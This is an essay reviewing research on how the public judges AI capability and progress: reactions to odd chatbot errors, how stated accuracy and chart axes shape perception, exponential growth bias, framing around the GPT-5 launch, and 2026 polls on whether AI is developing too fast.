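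Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a mistake in general. For someone who knows almost nothing about how an AI works, human performance is a sensible starting point. Learning about each task separately would avoid the error that projection can cause, but it would take much longer.

### A chatbot with strange answers

People can also project human expectations onto the kind of mistake an AI makes. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to a library of answers that humans have checked, so its mistakes are usually good answers to some other question. If asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a human could more easily make the first mistake.

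The researchers picked five pairs of real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but said a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. In July and August 2024, 905 current or expecting parents each read three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for 451 of the parents and strange ones for the other 454.

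Both groups lowered their opinion of Dewey after the mistakes. Expected accuracy fell 80% more, and trust 75% more, among those who saw strange mistakes than in the other group. At the end, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% (about six people) and 3.3% (about fifteen), respectively, used Dewey in the next three weeks. Because these numbers are so small, the evidence on beliefs is much firmer than the evidence on use.

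Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and participants had just read three good ones. A strange mistake still counted heavily against it, as it would against a human adviser who responded to a question about car seats with advice about baby food.

### Olympiad medals and miscounted letters

Human projection predicts that people will both trust exam results too much, as Bender worried, and miss real progress, as Lovely worried. When an AI wins a medal, Marta becomes too confident about easier tasks, which it may still fail. When it miscounts the letters in a word, she becomes too pessimistic about harder tasks, which it may be able to do.

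If she reads both stories, the order shouldn't matter. With the pass rates in the example, a hard success and an easy failure together leave her 40% confident that the AI is strong. But she would also find the combination bizarre, because a strong AI would produce it 1% of the time and a weak one 1.5%. She might well decide that one of the stories is wrong, or that the medal was a trick. If human difficulty didn't matter, the same pair of results would be unremarkable, because a strong AI would produce it 9% of the time and a weak one 24%.

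This suggests a problem for anyone who publicises medals. The more impressive the achievement by human standards, the odder a silly mistake looks next to it, and critics can easily find silly mistakes. Campaigners could explain in advance that AI's abilities are uneven. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that simple disclaimers about an AI's pattern of performance might make users' expectations more accurate, though they didn't test one.

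Projection may also distort the perceived pace of progress. Dreyfuss and Raux extended their theory to an AI that improves over time and a firm deciding when to adopt it. A firm that projects waits too long, because failures on easy tasks convince it that the AI can't do hard ones either. Once it adopts the AI, it uses the AI for everything, including tasks people still do better. If the public reasons the same way, steady progress could look like no progress for years and then a sudden leap. This is a mathematical result about firms, and Dreyfuss and Raux ran no experiment on how fast people think AI is improving.

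### How far one result spreads

Marta may not connect a mathematics medal with her business at all. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied which results people treat as relevant to which tasks. They use the term human generalisation function for the way people go from an AI's answer to one question to a belief about how it would answer another. They write the change in belief as

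Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Here b(x | f) is the probability a person assigns to AI model f answering question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is the probability they assign after seeing the model's answer to question x′.

They collected 18,972 such judgements from an online survey. The questions came from 79 tasks in two sets of AI benchmarks, covering school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and then revised their estimate.

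For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't revise their prediction about the second question after seeing how the AI answered the first. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, barely changed their expectations about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds and showed respondents more of those, so their dataset overstates how readily people generalise.

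When people did generalise, they followed recognisable patterns. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could predict fairly well from the text of two questions whether an AI's answer to one would change people's beliefs about the other. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect beliefs about a question on metabolism. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's beliefs about the AI's chemistry, but that a wrong one would make them doubt it, much as human projection implies. Across random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

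On this evidence, an olympiad medal should affect what Marta expects of AI in mathematics, and perhaps in bookkeeping, but not in writing to customers. A failure is somewhat more likely than a success to change her mind.

Other experiments found that people see AI as more of an all-rounder. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and a partner's, either another person's or an AI's. Two-thirds of them then learned the real scores. The researchers had matched the AIs to the human partners in each topic, so both kinds of partner had almost the same strengths and weaknesses.

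Without feedback, participants thought the AI had scored 3.0 points more than they had, and that another person had scored 0.8 points more. Even participants who received feedback saw the AI's abilities as much more closely linked across topics than a person's. When the AI scored lower than they expected in one topic, they lowered their estimates for the others, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. They noticed some differences between topics, and a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than a model with a single general ability. But their estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average.

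A newer experiment measured how much people's impression of an AI carries over from one kind of work to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults do ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with the three tasks in random order. A script made the AI right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. When participants rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task, they expected it to be three to four points higher at the start of the next. This effect came from their impression of the AI rather than its actual record.

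The difference from Vafa and colleagues' result probably comes from how much of a system's performance people saw. One answer to one question is weak evidence about an unrelated subject, and people mostly ignore it. After ten or more results from the same system, they have formed a general opinion of it and apply part of that opinion to other subjects. A single headline is more like one answer, but years of headlines about "AI" may be more like many results from one system, even if they describe dozens of different systems.

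### When people see more than one result

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether more evidence corrects a mistaken first impression. They had 117 people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and showed them after each problem whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the primary-level problems and 23% of the high-school ones right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

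Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used a "black box" with no human features. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of the Morgan group still drew an all-or-nothing conclusion and gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, who hadn't been told the problems' school levels, the black box also reduced overuse but didn't increase the share choosing the best policy. Consumer chatbots usually look more like Morgan than like a black box.

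*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found much less projection. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers staged one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

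Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about five cents, so a smaller effect could still exist. Participants who saw errors on simple diagrams did become slightly less optimistic about what AI could do for them in general. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the type of error mattered to people who rarely or never follow content about AI. That group most resembles the non-experts campaigners want to reach, but the result needs a proper test.

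Participants in this study saw ten results in order of difficulty and a summary of how many were failures. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI's odd weaknesses if they can easily see them. I find this more convincing than the idea that projection has disappeared. Someone who has seen nine successes and one silly error can judge the error rate directly, but someone who has seen only the error has to judge the AI by what that error would mean if a person made it. A benchmark score gives readers the error rate but usually doesn't show which items the AI missed, so it may keep them from overreacting to failures on easy items, but also from learning where the AI is weak.

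The gap between bids after one error and after five was also surprisingly small, at six cents. If participants had cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they saw, they would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. The gap was smaller partly because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do it.

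Biswas and colleagues found similar caution in their three-task experiment. They compared each change in belief with the change Bayes' rule required, given how firmly the participant had held the earlier belief. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen nine of its answers. One failure should lower their estimate to 63%. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

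That average is misleading, though, because half-sized changes weren't typical. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 240 people and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs didn't change at all after feedback. Among those that did, the changes were about 95% as large as Bayes' rule required. Selecting only the answers that moved makes the response look stronger, so the 95% figure doesn't prove that people reason almost perfectly when they pay attention.

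Participants who never changed their answer during a task finished it with estimates that were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. They had received equally surprising feedback, and knowledge of AI didn't predict whose answers would stay the same. Some may have learned nothing, and others may have changed their minds slightly but not bothered to move the slider, but the data don't show which people belong to which group.

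In a survey about benchmark gains, an average shift of five points could therefore come from everyone changing their answers a little or from a minority changing theirs a lot. Beliefs were also more likely to change when feedback was further from what the person expected, so a chart that confirms what Marta already thinks probably won't change her answer.

### Whether AI is still uneven in the same way

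The AI systems in these studies are old or imaginary. Kelly and colleagues collected their data in January 2023 with UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, question-answering systems that predate ChatGPT. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. Anthis and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues staged their AI's mistakes. Such systems are suitable for studying how people react, but they provide no evidence about where today's AI fails.

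The pattern that Dreyfuss and Raux found in ChatGPT 3.5 has almost certainly gone. A current leading model should get nearly all of their school problems right, so there is no longer a steady 20% failure rate for people to misjudge. Rising ARC-AGI-2 scores closed much of another gap. In 2026, Anthis and colleagues still give miscounted letters as an example of AI's unevenness, but the example was already well known in 2024.

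AI abilities are still uneven, as METR's findings on using a computer by sight and on scoring philosophical arguments show. The weak spots have shifted from short written questions, where anyone could find them in a minute, towards physical tasks and matters of judgement.

Projection will probably begin to make people overestimate chatbots. When chatbots often failed at things a child could do, ordinary users had plenty of reasons to underestimate them. As such failures become rarer, people will hear relatively more about successes on hard tasks, which raise their estimates of AI's ability. Vafa and colleagues found an early sign of this with GPT-4. It matched people's expectations better than the other seven models when right and wrong answers counted equally, but it came last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, because people had become too confident in it after seeing it succeed.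 The scores were very close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, the best of the eight, so this result is tentative.

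## How the presentation of a result changes how important it looks

Suppose an AI that reads invoices improves from 90% correct to 95%. Its developer could announce this as a rise of five percentage points, a relative rise of 5.6%, or a halving of errors, from 10% of invoices to 5%. All three describe the same gain, but the halving of errors sounds the most impressive.

How much a five-point gain in accuracy matters depends on the job. If a job has twenty steps, and each succeeds or fails independently, an AI that gets 90% of steps right will finish the whole job 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time, so calling the improvement "five points" makes it look much smaller than it is. For someone who only wants help with invoices and checks every one, the same gain saves five corrections per hundred invoices.

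| Change in score | Points gained | Relative rise | Errors removed | Chance of getting 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 10% | Under 0.001% before and after |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 5.6% | 50% | 12% to 36% |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1% | 50% | 67% to 82% |

The first change looks biggest when judged by relative rise, although it doesn't help with the twenty-step job. The choice of measure also affects how large real benchmark gains look. Between July and November 2026, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose by only 3.3 points, but the share of puzzles missed fell by 44%.

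Researchers have tested several ways of presenting an AI's performance, but they have mostly measured how much people trust the AI. Trust is closer to a belief about what the AI can do now than to a belief about how quickly AI is advancing.

### What people make of a stated accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked American crowdworkers to guess whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, people made a guess, saw a machine-learning model's guess, and could then change their own. In the first experiment, some of the 1,994 participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had guessed correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. The model made the same guesses in every group.

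People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure. Within each of these two groups, people responded very similarly, so cutting the stated error rate from 10% to 5% made almost no difference. The overall effect was modest. Stated accuracy accounted for about 4% of the variation in how often people's final guesses matched the model's, and 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its guess after disagreeing. A later review of the results in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) put agreement at about 75% when people read no accuracy figure and 80% when they read one of the two highest.

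Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. After that, stated accuracy accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% of the variation in switching. Offering a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference before or after the feedback.

A second experiment, with 757 people, varied how well participants saw the model perform. If it got all of the first 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had read that it was 60% accurate. If it got only 55% right, the difference disappeared. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. With this wider gap, the stated accuracy affected how much people followed the model even after they saw it perform poorly. The performance they saw also had an effect, whichever number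 they had read.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with a confidence score beside each of the model's guesses. The scores affected whether people believed the model was right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected both belief and behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin thought people might be relying too heavily on observed accuracy, since it came from only a few trials.

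A published score may therefore have the most influence on people who have never used the system. Someone who has spent a few weeks asking a chatbot about compost could easily be influenced more by its answers than by a percentage in the news. But in these experiments, separate groups each saw one score, and no one saw an old score next to a new one. Seeing 90% and 95% together might make the improvement easier to notice.

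Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had people try to spot deceptive reviews with a machine's help. People trusted the machine's predictions more when they saw any statement of its accuracy than when they saw none, even if the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Lowering the stated figure from 87% to 50% reduced trust only slightly. Restating the 50% as a frequency reduced trust by about another 10%, so some people probably hadn't understood what the percentage meant.

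Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) describes a study by Kim and Song in which people accepted an AI's suggestions more often when they read that it had an "80% accuracy rate" than when they read that it had a "20% error rate". But they accepted them most often when they read nothing about accuracy. People may compare a score with what they already assumed. 80% is disappointing if they expect software to be nearly perfect, while any figure may reassure someone who doubts that a machine can detect lies.

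### Accuracy, errors and analogies

Hunsicker and colleagues ran their own test of the two wordings, asking 468 people, mostly in Britain, to choose one of three AI systems for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The more accurate systems were harder to understand. Half the people read accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and the other half read error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. The researchers also stated each figure as a number of cases out of a hundred.

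Presenting results as error rates had no detectable effect on which system people chose, although it was expected to push them towards the most accurate one. People could see all three systems at once, which perhaps made the ranking obvious in either wording. The wording did affect how trustworthy people found the system they had chosen. The field of use mattered more, and participants gave accuracy more weight in medicine than elsewhere.

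"Errors fell from 10% to 5%" makes a benchmark gain sound larger than "accuracy rose from 90% to 95%", but it also reminds readers that the AI makes errors. A campaigner who uses the error figures might make progress look faster and the AI less trustworthy. That may suit someone warning about AI, but probably not a company selling it.

Analogies are another way to give a percentage meaning. In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people decided on ten loan applications with the help of an AI. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, and a second was also told that it was 75% accurate. A third was given the percentage and also told that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine.

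Neither the percentage nor the analogies helped people judge when to follow the AI. A second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from different fields, had the same result. The analogies slightly improved some ratings of trust but did not improve decisions. He et al. suspect that people understood the number well enough but overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI made the right decision only 43% of the time. The AI also gave wrong advice on four of the ten cases selected for the test, so anyone who always followed it would have been right 60% of the time instead of 75%.

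Earlier work on medical risk suggests that analogies can change how big a number feels without helping people compare it with another. In one study that He and colleagues review, an analogy with drawing a ball from a jar lowered the perceived size of a 1-in-100 risk from 3.5 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale. It lowered the perceived size of a 1-in-900 risk from 3.1 to 2.1, so the perceived gap between the two risks stayed the same. Someone explaining a benchmark gain needs readers to see the gap between two scores. More familiar analogies, such as comparing a medical treatment to a car alarm, have worked better.

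In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 participants watched an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant over several rounds. The change had no detectable effect on their trust. About half of them also corrected the system's mistakes. In this group, those who saw accuracy rise were more likely than those who saw no change to agree that the system was updating correctly. They had apparently noticed the improvement without trusting the system more. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on trust, but it supports measuring perceived pace separately from trust.

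### Better than which people?

Yin and colleagues also explored why people changed their behaviour after seeing the model's results. The data were consistent with people comparing the model's score with their own and following the model more if it had done better, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy. Readers of headlines such as "AI reaches human level" get a similar comparison, but with people someone else has chosen.

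In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that this percentile seemed to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below average. Compared with people who took it in July, the same score was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

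GPT-4's reported score was still a pass, and current models are far better. But "top 10%" and "slightly below the typical successful candidate" describe the same score, and they give very different impressions of how good a lawyer the model would be. The choice of description matters more because people tend to judge an AI's score as they would a person's.

Charts can build the same choice into their axes. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) updated a well-known figure that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Each line starts at −1, which stands for the best system tested when the benchmark came out, and 0 stands for human performance. The formula for a score X is

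(X − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The chart makes it easy to see that AI often reaches the human line faster on newer benchmarks, and Contextual AI notes that scientists and publications used the earlier version to demonstrate accelerating progress. But the same vertical distance represents different score gains on different benchmarks. If people score 90% on two benchmarks, an AI that starts at 40% on one has to gain 25 points to get halfway to the human line, while an AI that starts at 86% on the other has to gain only two.

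The human score used for comparison also determines whether an AI counts as above or below human level. AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 started at about 3%, and the latest top score is 95.8%, which compares differently with each of the three human figures that Chollet and colleagues reported.

| Human score used for ARC-AGI-2 | Where 95.8% appears on the chart |
|---|---|
| 66%, pooled over all attempts | 0.47, well above the human line |
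| 75%, average per puzzle | 0.29, above the human line |
| 100%, every puzzle solved by at least two people | −0.04, just below the human line |

A chart-maker who used the last row could honestly say that AI had nearly reached human level, while one who used the first could say that AI had far surpassed people. Most readers would have no reason to suspect that the claims differed because of the human scores used for comparison.

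The test setup can affect how important a result looks as much as the human score does. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions, while the adapted one better shows what this model can do with suitable software around it.

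To a non-expert, 100% suggests that AI has finished the test, while 70.3% suggests that nearly a third of it is left. Plotting an older model's score on the standard setup next to Astra's 100% would be worse, because part of the apparent gain would come from the change in setup. A chart for the public should therefore use one setup throughout and name it, even if that means giving up the rounder number.

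### Steep curves and straight lines

Time horizons raise a different problem because they have no ceiling and have been doubling. Suppose an AI's horizon rises from one hour to two in four months and keeps doubling at that rate. After another two years it will have doubled six more times, to 128 hours, but someone who expects it to grow by an hour every four months will predict eight hours.

Psychologists and economists call this kind of mistake exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used a simple model of it, which one can write as

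perceived future value = present value × (true growth factor)^(1 − θ)

θ measures the bias, and a θ of 0 means there is none. The horizon in the example grows by a factor of 64, but someone with a θ of 0.5 would expect it to grow by a factor of only 8, the square root of 64, and so predict 16 hours.

People can greatly underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend rapidly growing series of numbers and found that two-thirds of them often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth didn't help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success in three studies of Americans in late March 2020, reported in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*. People tended to see the virus's growth as linear, and instructions on avoiding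 this mistake increased both their estimates and their support for distancing.

During the pandemic, researchers also tested how charts should show growth. On a linear axis, equal distances mean equal amounts, so steady doubling appears as a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances mean equal multiples, so the same doubling appears as a straight line. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Americans to see deaths on one of the two axes. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of those with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions.

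Researchers disagree about whether logarithmic charts affect policy views. In *Graphs with Logarithmic Axes Distort Lay Judgments* (2020), Ryan and Evers found that people who saw logarithmic charts considered covid less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. Teaching them about the axes reduced the effect but didn't remove it. But in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (2020), Sevi and colleagues found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement. The evidence that logarithmic charts confuse people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people less concerned.

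Past AI progress can look quite different on linear and logarithmic axes. METR's estimates of the 50% horizon were about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On a linear axis just tall enough for GPT-5, GPT-4 would be 4% of the way up, and almost all the progress would seem to have happened since. On a logarithmic axis running from GPT-3 to GPT-5, GPT-4 would be 51% of the way up, and progress before and after it would look about equal. The linear chart probably makes AI progress look faster and more sudden to a non-expert. It also hides the earlier growth, which is the best reason to take the recent growth seriously.

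The covid results apply only partly to AI. People knew what a death was and had followed the pandemic in the news for weeks, while few have any feeling for a 50% time horizon. The instructions that corrected people's estimates of the virus also had a firm basis, because each infected person can infect several others until something stops the spread. No comparably simple mechanism guarantees that an AI's horizon will double again, and researchers disagree about whether it will, with Ge and colleagues forecasting a plateau. Marta could learn to extend the curve correctly and still not know whether the trend will last.

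Exponential growth bias also barely applies to ordinary benchmark percentages, which can't keep doubling. The bigger risk with those scores is that people mistake saturation for slowing progress. A campaigner who switches from an accuracy chart to a horizon chart avoids that problem but introduces logarithmic axes, which confuse people.

### The words around the number

Critics often accuse developers and journalists of exaggerating AI's abilities with anthropomorphic language, which describes software as if it were a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Some versions described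 how the models "think", and others referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

The researchers compared the wordings on 13 outcomes, including AI's effect on society, the risk of losing control of it, and whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. They used Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the question about teachers. For language models alone, the evidence weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers and was inconclusive on five other outcomes. A small effect therefore remains possible, and years of exposure to such language might have a larger effect than a single session.

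Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. One passage referred to the "rapid and unpredictable progression of AI capabilities". These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The first change is more convincing because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. For safety testing, they asked different questions each time, always in the same order, so the different questions could explain some of that change.

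Reading about rapid progress didn't make this group more likely to expect AI to replace human work. A combined measure of six questions on the subject favoured the conclusion that nothing had changed. The measure included people's preferences as well as their forecasts, so it doesn't cleanly show how fast they think AI is advancing, but it was the closest one in the study. A warning can evidently make people more negative about AI without changing how far they expect it to replace people.

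The subject of a result may matter more than its wording. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, a 2025 discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Nikolova and Angrisani surveyed 1,491 adults from a nationally representative American panel in March and April 2024. Half of them read short passages about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. The others read about non-AI scientific advances in the same fields. After each passage, participants rated how much they trusted the advance, understood it and thought it could benefit humanity, and said whether it made them afraid or excited.

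People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in linguistics and 1.22 in dating. In medicine, the gap was close to zero among men and about 0.35 among women. Prior knowledge of AI or science made no difference to the results, which is a little surprising if unfamiliarity is the main reason for distrust. Some personality traits mattered in medicine and dating, but none did in linguistics.

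The paired passages differed in much more than whether they involved AI. In the linguistics pair, the AI passage described what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do, and the other explained how babies learn language from rhythm. In the dating pair, the AI passage covered romantic chatbots such as Replika, and the other covered hormones and the brain. A reader could easily distrust the idea of a chatbot girlfriend and accept a finding about oxytocin without having any general view of AI. The experiment therefore can't separate distrust of AI from dislike of these particular uses.

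The experiment suggests that the choice of example affects how welcome an advance seems. Fear contributed most to the trust gap in linguistics, where the AI passage listed what language models could do. In medicine, where the AI detected cervical cancer, lower excitement contributed most and fear very little. People would probably welcome a benchmark result in cancer diagnosis more than one in writing, even if the scores were identical. But participants did not say how fast they thought AI was advancing, and people may readily believe that a technology they distrust is improving quickly.

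### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI's livestream launching GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 included a badly drawn bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without its extended reasoning, but its bar was taller than o3's, which represented 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as GPT-4o's, which represented 30.8%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup". The mistake made GPT-5 look better than its score warranted, but much of the coverage was unflattering.

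Garrison Lovely collected headlines about whether AI progress was slowing in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. New Scientist said that GPT-5's modest gains suggested it was, the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. New Scientist's reporter told Lovely that GPT-5's improvement on many benchmarks was smaller than the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One of the reporter's two examples was HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 got nothing right. Whether GPT-5's improvement was smaller depends on how the improvements are expressed.

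| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained on HumanEval | 67 | 26.4 |
| Share of HumanEval errors removed | 67% | 80% |
| Multiple by which the 50% time horizon grew | 33 | 27 |
| Human working time added to the horizon | About 5 minutes | About 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| Average doubling time of the horizon | 6.7 months | 6.1 months |

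GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point rise on HumanEval, because it had at most 33 points left to gain. The horizon grew by a smaller multiple, which Lovely took as a possible sign of a relative slowdown, but it also had five months less to grow. Adjusted for the shorter period, it doubled slightly faster than before. The estimates for individual models are too uncertain to prove that progress sped up, but these figures show little sign of a slowdown.

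Lovely thinks GPT-5 seemed disappointing mainly because of an unfair comparison. When GPT-4 came out, people compared it with the much older technology behind ChatGPT. They compared GPT-5 with rival models that were only a few months old, and it didn't beat all of them at everything. OpenAI had also released its biggest improvements in reasoning before GPT-5, under other names. Lovely thinks the model OpenAI announced in December 2024 could have been called GPT-5 and would have seemed worthier of the name. If so, a different label would have made the same technical progress look like a leap instead of a disappointment.

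We can't tell from the coverage of GPT-5's launch whether the flawed charts or something else changed anyone's mind. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning, the launch had technical faults, and users often couldn't tell which model was answering them. Altman had also raised expectations by comparing GPT-5 to an adviser with a PhD. Any of these could have led to disappointed articles even if the charts had been perfect. Headlines also reflect what journalists and editors concluded, which may differ from what their readers believed, and Altman told reporters that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release.

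Some people in government repeated the pessimistic reading. Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was struck by how widely people in Washington were already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, saying it made sense for people to focus on AI's applications instead of abstract ideas like artificial general intelligence, but left out his next point, that the technology was still progressing very rapidly. The newspaper updated the article after he complained publicly.

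## Public expectations of AI progress while benchmark scores rose

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports these figures from a poll of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. Most adults thought development was too fast even though headlines the year before had described AI as hitting a wall.

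The share of people who said AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same seven months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, with 19% happy with the pace, 2% finding it too slow and 16% unsure. The best commercial score on ARC-AGI-2 more than doubled between December 2025 and July 2026. Much of that rise probably came between the two polls, so at first sight the public appears not to have noticed it.

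The polls are too different to support that conclusion. Pew let people say they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked one of the three answers about pace. Among people who gave an opinion, the share answering "too quickly" was 75% in Pew's poll and about 66% in AP-NORC's. The polls could therefore show opinion staying level or falling by about nine points, depending on whether people who weren't sure are counted.

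Poll results can also shift within weeks. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer. The overall share must therefore have been below 71%, although AI progress had hardly slowed in between.

### A fast pace and too fast a pace

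"Too quickly" is a value judgement. People who choose it are comparing AI's speed with the speed they would like, or the speed they think schools, employers and lawmakers can handle. Someone could believe that AI is improving slowly and still find it too fast because nobody in their town has made any rules for it. A person with asthma who hopes AI will help find a cure could consider even an astonishing rate of improvement about right.

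The party split in AP-NORC's poll also suggests that the question measures more than beliefs about technology. Among Democrats, 76% answered "too quickly," compared with 54% of Republicans. Supporters of both parties can use the same chatbots and read the same benchmark scores, so the 22-point gap probably has more to do with whom they trust to manage AI. In YouGov's poll four months earlier, the gap was only five points. Different wording and the approaching midterm elections could each explain part of the change.

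Pollsters can blur the distinction between thinking AI is advancing quickly and thinking it is advancing too quickly. After reporting its "too quickly" results, YouGov remarks that most Americans think AI is "advancing quickly", which is probably true but is a separate claim.

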